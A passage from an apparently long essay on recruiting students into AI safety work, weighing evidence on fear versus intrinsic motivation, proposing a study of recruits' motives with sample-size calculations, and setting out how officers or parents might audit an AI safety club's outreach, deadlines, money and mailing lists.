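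Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and left in 2018, makes the most extreme version of the case. He says he later realized he had been using fear of the end of the world like an addictive drug. In a late 2022 LessWrong essay, he argues that the body's emergency response is for threats a person can escape by acting within minutes. He says AI isn't such a threat, so someone whose heart pounds when she thinks about it is misreading her immediate surroundings, even if her beliefs about AI are correct. Valentine thinks people in this state are usually covering up some other pain, and that worrying about AI relieves it for a while without treating the cause, as alcohol does. He concludes that they can't help with the real problem, and will probably make it worse, until they have learned to notice the fear in their bodies and let it settle.

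One commenter answered with the example of someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days and knows that the door opens with a five-digit code. Trying every code at one per second takes up to 28 hours, so a few minutes' delay wouldn't matter, but the person should still start now. Another reader replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help with entering numbers. That seems right, but the example shows that urgency differs from panic, and Valentine's essay makes it easy to confuse the two.

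Others thought he was generalizing from himself. One said that most good work in history was probably done by people still sorting out their emotions, and another warned that "I must heal first" can paralyse someone as much as fear of AI. The most damaging objection was that his argument allows no disagreement, because he treats the wish to dispute it as a symptom of addiction. Organizers make the same mistake when they treat every sceptic of AI risk as someone in denial.

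The essay did describe some readers accurately. One had spent much time brooding over AI strategy as a form of escapism, and said that learning to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Looking inward seldom helped him stop. What helped most was finding other sources of social security, since his standing among his friends had depended on being the sort of person who brooded. Anna Salamon, another co-founder of the centre, had talked to hundreds of people who were coming to take such scenarios seriously. Some stopped feeling entitled to rest, or agonized over whether they could still buy hot cocoa. These accounts can't show how common the trouble is, because readers who had none had less reason to write.

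### What psychologists have measured

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) is the largest relevant analysis. It combines 183 samples, with a total of 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and sport. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because the activity itself is enjoyable or interesting. Its average correlation with performance was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.35 for quality of work (34 samples) and 0.26 for quantity (78 samples).

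A correlation of 0.35 means that if you picked two people at random, the one who enjoyed the work more would do it better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Cerasoli and colleagues considered intrinsic motivation and incentives such as pay and prizes together, intrinsic motivation predicted quality much better (a weight of 0.35, against 0.06 for incentives), while incentives predicted quantity slightly better (0.33 against 0.24).

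Research depends mostly on quality, so this seems to favor recruiting people who like the work, but there are reasons to be careful. The correlation between motivation and performance was 0.39 when performance was judged subjectively and 0.26 when it was measured objectively, which suggests that keen people seem a little better than they are. People also enjoy what they are good at, so some of the influence probably runs from performance to motivation. The biggest gap is that fear of catastrophe is neither a reward nor the opposite of enjoyment. The studies measured how people felt about their current work, but a recruiter controls only how they first hear about it, and a researcher who joined because she was terrified may now love the mathematics.

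Experiments on stress come closer to testing the effects of fear. *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined 76 experiments. People who expected a little evaluation of their work were more creative than a comparison group, but those who expected a lot were less creative. Stress that people couldn't control reduced creativity, and more of it reduced creativity further. *The Double-Edged Sword of Stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025), a newer analysis, found that stress slightly reduced creativity overall, by 0.20 standard deviations. Stressors such as time pressure and physical discomfort reduced it by 0.45, which means that roughly two-thirds of the unstressed people did better than the average stressed person. Time pressure harmed adults' creativity the most.

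The findings on control and time pressure should worry organizers most, because a student who believes Coxon's one-year deadline faces a threat she can't control and has very little time. But laboratory stress usually lasts minutes, and the creative tasks are short, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick. Someone who spends three years on a hard problem can recover from a bad week. Over that time she may also get used to a threat or be worn down by it, and a short experiment can't show which will happen.

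Studies of ordinary jobs cover longer periods. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees. Each of the seven sources of stress it examined, including overload, unclear duties, job insecurity and an uncertain environment, was associated with worse performance on average. The direction of cause is again unclear, since people who perform badly have good reason to feel insecure. Fear of extinction was not among the seven, but newcomers to AI safety face many of the others, and those who move from one three-month project to the next may worry more about rent than about AI.

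Stress can also improve performance. According to LePine, Podsakoff and LePine (2005), demands that people see as challenges improve performance directly and by raising motivation, although the strain they cause takes away some of the benefit. Demands that people see as hindrances, such as office politics, lower performance directly and through strain and lost motivation. A researcher may see a possible AI catastrophe as a challenge if she thinks her work might help, or as a severe hindrance if she thinks nothing will. The fear-appeal studies found that efficacy matters in a similar way. Managers may therefore influence a newcomer's work more than the recruiter who first alarmed her, because they can give her a problem she is able to make progress on.

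### Who stays

The psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion for an activity. With harmonious passion, a person has chosen the activity freely and it leaves room for the rest of her life. With obsessive passion, she feels she has to do it, often because her self-respect or other people's acceptance depends on it. People with either kind may work very long hours. Studies tend to link obsessive passion with burnout and with conflict between work and the rest of life, though many rely on self-report questionnaires. Fear could lead to either kind, but a club makes the obsessive kind more likely if a member would lose her friends by leaving, which is close to what the brooding LessWrong reader described.

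Activists are the nearest comparison for safety researchers, who also work on a frightening problem they can't solve alone. Much of the research on activist burnout consists of interviews with small numbers of people who have burned out. These interviews are good evidence of what wears activists down, such as colleagues who regard rest as selfish. They can't show how many activists burn out, or whether frightened activists burn out sooner than hopeful ones, because the researchers didn't interview a comparable group who hadn't burned out. Most activists are also unpaid, whereas employed safety researchers have a salary and probably paid leave.

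Training programmes have better records of who stays, though they don't publish them by motive. The 80% figure MATS gives for its alumni could be consistent with a large difference between groups. Suppose 100 alumni included 60 who joined out of fear and 40 who joined out of curiosity. The programme would report 80% if 48 of the first group and 32 of the second were still in the field, in which case both groups would have stayed at the same rate. It would also report 80% if the numbers were 45 and 35, but then the frightened group would have lost a quarter of its members and the curious group only an eighth.

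Even separate figures wouldn't settle the question, because MATS selects largely on ability, and able people find jobs whatever drew them in. If the curious alumni had arrived with better programming skills, they might stay longer simply because employers wanted them more. The programme also introduces participants to mentors and funders, so some of the 80% reflects those connections.

Publication counts and job placements are also common measures, but both have problems. Publication counts mostly measure quantity, and Cerasoli and colleagues' results suggest that a difference in motivation would show up more clearly in quality. Georgia Tech's club lists alumni at Anthropic, but a job at an AI company can mean testing models for dangerous behaviour or making them more powerful. An organizer who counts both kinds of job as success can't tell whether fear kept anyone working on safety.

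### A study that would answer the question

A programme could start by asking applicants to divide 100 points among their reasons for joining, such as fear of catastrophe, interest in the problems, moral duty, career prospects and friends in the field. It would ask separately how often worry about AI disturbs their sleep or work, because someone drawn in by fear may have calmed down since. The programme would have to keep the answers from the selectors and tell applicants so, or applicants would write what they think the selectors want to hear.

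A study of this question should record people's reasons for joining when they apply, because a researcher asked five years later may remember a nobler or tidier reason than the one she had. It should also keep each applicant's score on the programme's work test, to compare people of similar ability, and include some rejected applicants. If selectors let in frightened people only when they were exceptionally good, a study of accepted applicants alone would make fear look like a better motive than it is.

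The study would check what everyone was doing after two years and again after five, and collect a piece of work from those still in research. Some participants will have left research and have nothing to send, so the study should also pay everyone, including them, to spend two days on the same small research problem. At least two experts, one of them from outside the AI safety community, would rate each piece without knowing the author's name, employer or motives. Raters will recognize some of the work because the field is so small, and they should say when they do.

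The sample has to be large because the difference is probably small. Suppose that the two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in quality, which would put the average member of the better group ahead of about 62% of the other. That is less than half as strong as the link between enjoyment and quality in Cerasoli and colleagues' analysis, but what first drew someone in should matter less than how she feels about her work now. Suppose also that a quarter of participants joined mainly out of fear. The usual formula for the total number of people is

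N = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*²)

where *p* is the share in the smaller group and *d* is the difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ratings, nobody drops out | 7.84 ÷ (0.25 × 0.75 × 0.09) | 465 |
| Ratings with a reliability of 0.7 | 465 ÷ 0.7 | 664 |
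| 40% stop taking part within five years | 664 ÷ 0.6 | 1,107 |

Measuring whether people stay would take a similar number of participants. If 50% of the frightened recruits and 60% of the others remained after five years, the study would have to trace about 1,035 people to detect the difference. Enrolling 1,200 would be enough for both purposes if the study could find out what 86% of them were doing, which is easier than getting them to do a two-day task. MATS would need ten rounds to supply that many. SPAR has a much larger intake and could do it in two or three if nearly everyone agreed, though many of its participants are beginners who may never have planned a research career.

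Such a study could show that frightened recruits do worse, but other differences between the groups might explain the result. The best way to rule those out would be to randomly assign students to receive frightening or calm invitations and follow them into research, but this isn't feasible because it would take too many invitations. If 3% of recipients signed up and 4% of those got a job in the field, as in the imaginary club with two jobs among 50 participants, it would take about 290,000 invitations to produce the roughly 350 researchers needed for even the simplest comparison.

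Programmes can run a smaller experiment on people who have already joined. A reader of Valentine's essay suggested giving a research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode", and seeing which made more progress. Nobody should frighten researchers for an experiment, but a programme could give a random half of its participants a short course on handling worry at the start and offer the other half the same course at the end, then have experts rate the projects blind. That would test whether reducing fear improves the work, but it would not show what kind of people fear recruits. The experiment would need several hundred participants. Given what happened to three of Soares's readers, the programme should also check that those who took the course early still wanted to work on AI safety afterwards.

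## How to judge a recruitment programme

A university officer who received a complaint about a club this morning, or a parent whose daughter wants to go on the club's retreat, has to judge how the programme treats students now. A five-year study of researchers' motives won't help them. Several organizations have written rules that would help, but few of those rules bind an AI safety club.

### Rules that already exist

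The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Framing Outreach* advises student organizers to treat outreach as "an invitation, not as persuasion". It also suggests closing fellowship applications within the first two weeks of term, because this "forces people to commit before things get busy". The centre may only mean that students fill their calendars quickly, which is true, but the two pieces of advice could support opposite decisions about whether to set a midnight deadline. In her advice to new organizers, McCurdy warns against "sales funnel" tactics and says that after "a few" messages it may be best to let go of someone who has stopped coming, though some students would find a third message pushy.

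The Centre for Effective Altruism can enforce more through its money. To get one of its *Group Support Grants*, a group needs an approved organizer. Organizers are interviewed for 20 to 25 minutes about effective altruism and how to run a group, and about three-quarters of active lead organizers pass. Groups must report on their spending, and they normally get money for at most one retreat a semester. The grant page limits spending on snacks to $6 a head but has no rules on deadlines, pressure or honesty with students. Groups devoted only to AI safety can't apply for these grants.

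Those groups go to Kairos, which can turn down an applicant or stop funding a club. According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '25!* (2025), applicants write answers and record a short reply to one question, and Kairos makes most decisions without a call. The programme's website, *Pathfinder Fellowship*, lists workshops on campus outreach but no rules for it, and Kairos' announcement that it was taking over the funding has none either. The agreements clubs accept may include such rules, so an officer should ask to see one. A paragraph in them about recruiting would probably do more than any existing code, because Kairos controls the money.

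Some organizations in the movement have written rules about conduct. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* covers everyone at its events and in its online spaces, with penalties ranging from a private conversation to a permanent ban. It provides for an outside contact for complaints about senior staff, but the name is still "to be confirmed". The protocol deals with abuse and harassment, so a one-sided talk wouldn't break it. *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* (Wise, Darnell and colleagues, 2026) offers effective altruism groups codes of conduct and advice on appointing a contact person, but doesn't require groups to use them.

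Universities control rooms and official recognition. SUNY's *Discrimination and campus organizations* gives the example of New Paltz, where a society must file a constitution promising not to exclude students on grounds such as race or creed. That doesn't restrict how the society recruits. Rules about pressure mostly apply to religious groups:

- Emory University's *Avoiding Mind-Control Groups and Groups with Cult-Like Practices* (2022) bans deception and "outreach that involves pressure or exploits vulnerabilities" in recognized religious and philosophical communities. Students can report a group to the office of spiritual life.
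- University of Chicago's *Annual Registration* for spiritual groups has them affirm that students join or leave "without pressure or coercion of any kind". Groups also agree to take people off mailing lists when asked.
- Marquette University's *Religious Activities Policy* forbids "manipulative appeals which bypass a person's critical faculties".
- Pacific Lutheran University's *Policy on Religious Groups* reserves the right to restrict or prohibit groups over "coercive, or confrontational proselytizing".
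- University of Hertfordshire's *Sharing your faith and beliefs on campus* lets people share their beliefs "respectfully and without pressure, harassment or intimidation".

Emory's rules might cover an AI safety club as "philosophical", but in most places rules like these wouldn't apply because the club isn't religious. A club can also operate without university recognition, which the Centre for Effective Altruism doesn't require of the groups it funds. If an unrecognised club funds itself, none of the codes above applies to it, but the law still does, as do the university's rules if it meets on campus.

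Admissions officers and graduate employers have more detailed standards. NACAC's *Guide to Ethical Practice in College Admission* (2025), from the American admissions counsellors' association, calls for choices that are "informed, well-considered, and free from coercion". Under the guide, colleges should let students wait until May 1 to accept a place, and recruiters should not earn commissions for each student they enrol, with an exception for some agents abroad. It also asks colleges to tell students on a waiting list how many people got in from it in past years. Clubs should similarly tell students the odds of getting into MATS.

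The association's members once had to follow its code. After the US Justice Department objected to parts of it on antitrust grounds in 2017, the association turned it into recommendations. Voss and Talmage (2025), in *Ethical Navigation*, describe an imaginary student whose college offers her first pick of housing if she pays a deposit in February, before she has heard about financial aid elsewhere. Her school counsellor can no longer file a formal complaint, but he can show her the recommendations and help her ask the college for more time.

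The *Advisory Opinion* from NACE, the association of American colleges and graduate employers, says that one to two weeks to consider a job offer is common and that less "can constitute undue pressure". NACE doesn't enforce a minimum. Pomona College's *Offer and Interview Guidelines and Ethics* asks employers for two to three weeks. These periods don't apply to student clubs, but a parent can still compare a club's deadline with them. If a club wants an answer about a summer placement by Friday, it is giving her daughter less time than Pomona asks employers to give.

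### The audit

An officer should first ask for everything the club sent last term, including reminders, since organizers usually take most care over the first email. The officer will find many of the faults by asking the four questions about manipulation, but only with the club's own records to check against. "Our alumni work at leading labs" may mislead students if those records show only two such alumni in four years. A parent can ask her daughter to forward the emails, and a student can count how many arrive after she stops replying.

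The next step is to sit in on a session, preferably in the middle of the course. The facilitator should know that a visitor will come at some point, but not which week. The visitor should write down whether the facilitator answers the first serious objection, admits he can't, or thanks the student and carries on. If he carries on, the visitor should also note whether he returns to it later. The facilitator will probably behave better than usual with a visitor present, so a good session is weaker evidence than a bad one. A parent who can't attend can ask for the reading list and check whether it includes an author who thinks the club is wrong.

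Someone outside the club should then interview students who left. The interviewer should first ask what was going on when the student stopped coming, and only later ask about pressure. He should ask some students who finished the same questions, and he shouldn't invite anyone back. McCurdy also tells organizers to notice whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students leave more often, since their reasons for leaving may have nothing to do with the ideas.

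After that, find out what the club counts. The latest report to its funder will show what it wants credit for. McCurdy points out that free snacks are enough to raise attendance. She also tells organizers to concentrate on their most engaged members, so a club can follow her advice and still learn nothing about everyone else. Better measures include:

- how many students can explain both the argument and the best objection to it
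- how many members disagree with the club and still come
- how long students had between a request and the deadline for answering it
- what happened to applicants who were turned down
- what the club changed after a complaint

Clubs can game these measures too. For example, an organizer could coach everyone to recite the same objection, so whoever marks the answers should ask a follow-up question.

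Finally, an officer should check the money and the contact list. The Centre for Effective Altruism will pay a grant into an organizer's personal bank account, and most of its groups use a personal account. It asks groups to keep receipts only for purchases over $500, so the officer should ask for the spending sheet to see smaller ones. He should also ask who can open the contact list, and who will have it after the present organizers graduate. Hazem and galchen2 (2026), in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, say that students reviving a club active until late 2024 were regaining access to its email, Slack and data. That is a sensible way to revive a club, but a student who signed up years ago may hear from people she has never met. New organizers should write to the old list once, say where they got the addresses, and delete anyone who doesn't ask to stay.

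### An invented programme

The numbers in this example are invented. A club runs a retreat and an eight-week course that takes four hours a week. The students who apply for research programmes all come from the retreat.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory talk | 120 | |
| Enrolled in the course | 60 | 50% |
| Finished the course | 35 | 58% |
| Went on the retreat | 12 | 34% |
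| Applied to a research programme | 5 | 42% |
| Got a job | 1 | 20% |

The club could truthfully tell its funder that one in five applicants got a job, but a student deciding whether to enrol needs to know that only one in 60 enrolled students did. Even that figure is unreliable, because if the club averages one job a year, it would have none in more than a third of years by chance alone. A funder who cuts its grant after a year with no jobs may be punishing it for bad luck. The student who got the job might also have found it without the club.

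The number of jobs also doesn't account for the time the other students spent on the course. The 35 who finished spent 1,120 hours on it between them. If the other 25 left after three weeks on average, they spent another 300. One job is a poor result for 1,420 hours of students' time unless the course was worth taking for its own sake, and the funder can find that out only by asking the students who didn't get jobs.

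Suppose an outsider contacts the 25 who dropped out and 15 reply. Seven say they were too busy, three that the reading was too easy, two that it was making them sleep badly, and three that the facilitator brushed off their objections. Nobody knows why the other ten left, so the number who left over brushed-off objections could be anywhere from three to 13, or 12% to 52% of those who dropped out. The club therefore can't conclude from these replies that the problem was minor.

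The interviewer then asks 15 students who finished, and three of them also say the facilitator brushed off their objections. This habit may therefore not be what drove people away, but the club should still correct it. Somebody should also check that the two students who slept badly are all right now, whatever the percentages show.

The club also asked students to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Among the 35 who finished the course, the average estimate rose ten points, from 22% to 32%. The 25 who left had started at 10%, which brought the starting average for all 60 students down to 17%. Comparing that 17% with the finishers' 32% gives a rise of 15 points, but five of those points come from losing the less worried students. A club that compares everyone who enrolled with only those who finished can appear to persuade students when it is only losing sceptics.

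The ten-point rise is still real, so the next step is to check what the students learned. In the first and last weeks, each of the 35 students wrote the best objection they could to the club's view. Two markers, one of them a sceptic, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which week each came from. The average score went from 1.4 to 1.5, so the students became more worried but not noticeably better at explaining why they might be wrong.

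Even if the argument for worrying is strong and the objections are weak, a student who has seen why an objection is weak should be able to state it. If the objection score didn't rise, it is more likely that the course hardly taught the objections or that students picked up the conclusion from one another. To tell which, the markers can also score how well students explain the case *for* worrying. If only that score rose, from 1.5 to 3, the students learned one side. If neither score rose, deference or friendship probably influenced them more than the reading did. The same ten-point change would be much less troubling if the objection score had also risen to 3.

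### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close in two days | The course starts next week | Ask when the organizers will read them |
| Every member agrees with the club | Worried students are the likeliest to join | Ask whether sceptics still get dinner invitations |
| The facilitator can't name a good critic | He is new | See whether he has found one by next week |
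| Nearly half the students drop out | Exams, or dull reading | Interview them |
| A member changes her subject or takes leave | She has found work she prefers | Ask whom she consulted outside the club and whether she can go back |
| The organizer writes again after getting no reply | He thought she was busy | See whether he stops when she says no |
| The club isn't registered with the university | It is new, or somebody forgot the form | Ask whether it has applied |
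| A grant goes into a student's own account | The funder allows it, and a university account takes longer | Ask for the spending sheet |

Emory's list of warning signs also includes a lack of official recognition and pressure on students to change their subject or leave university. Its last sign, that mind-control groups often deny being cults, doesn't help identify them, because an innocent club would deny it too. A single sign from the table doesn't prove much either. An officer should worry more when several appear together, or when an organizer hears about one and does nothing about it.

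### What a volunteer club can afford

A club can do most of this in about eight hours a term. Rereading its emails takes an hour, adding the questions to its forms takes ten minutes, and publishing the six numbers in the first table takes half an hour. A member of the debating society can visit one 90-minute session. Ten 15-minute calls to people who left take two and a half hours. Two clubs can swap lists for these calls, with the students' permission, so that nobody has to complain to her own facilitator. Marking 70 short objections takes two people a little over an hour each.

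A club with time for only one of these checks should call the people who left, because it has no other way to hear from them. Following students for several years is too much work for volunteers, so funders should pay for it. A student can do the easiest check herself by asking for another week to decide. A fair organizer will nearly always say yes or explain why he can't.

### Why not audit the chess club?

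The more a society asks of students, the more scrutiny it should face. Organizers can fairly object that nobody interviews people who quit the chess club, but a chess club doesn't ask its members to change career. Groups that ask a lot of students already face some scrutiny. Chicago's spiritual groups make their promises every year, and Pomona tells banks how long to keep a job offer open.

The objection is stronger for societies that resemble AI safety clubs. A student consulting society may also steer first-years towards a career and take money from firms that want to hire those students. If an officer audits the AI safety club and ignores the consulting society, he is probably reacting to how strange the club's beliefs are. He should ask both groups who funds them and how many of their members get the jobs they advertise.

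Scrutiny can also become an excuse for suppressing an argument. Marquette University bans proselytizing by any inside or outside group that uses its facilities, and lists "unjust or uncharitable references to others' beliefs" as a possible sign of it. That rule is so vague that a university official could stop a talk on extinction because a listener found it unfair to AI companies. Officials should regulate deadlines, money, mailing lists and overnight trips, but leave the club free to say that AI may kill everyone. Before acting on a complaint, they can ask whether they would still object if a climate society had sent the same email.
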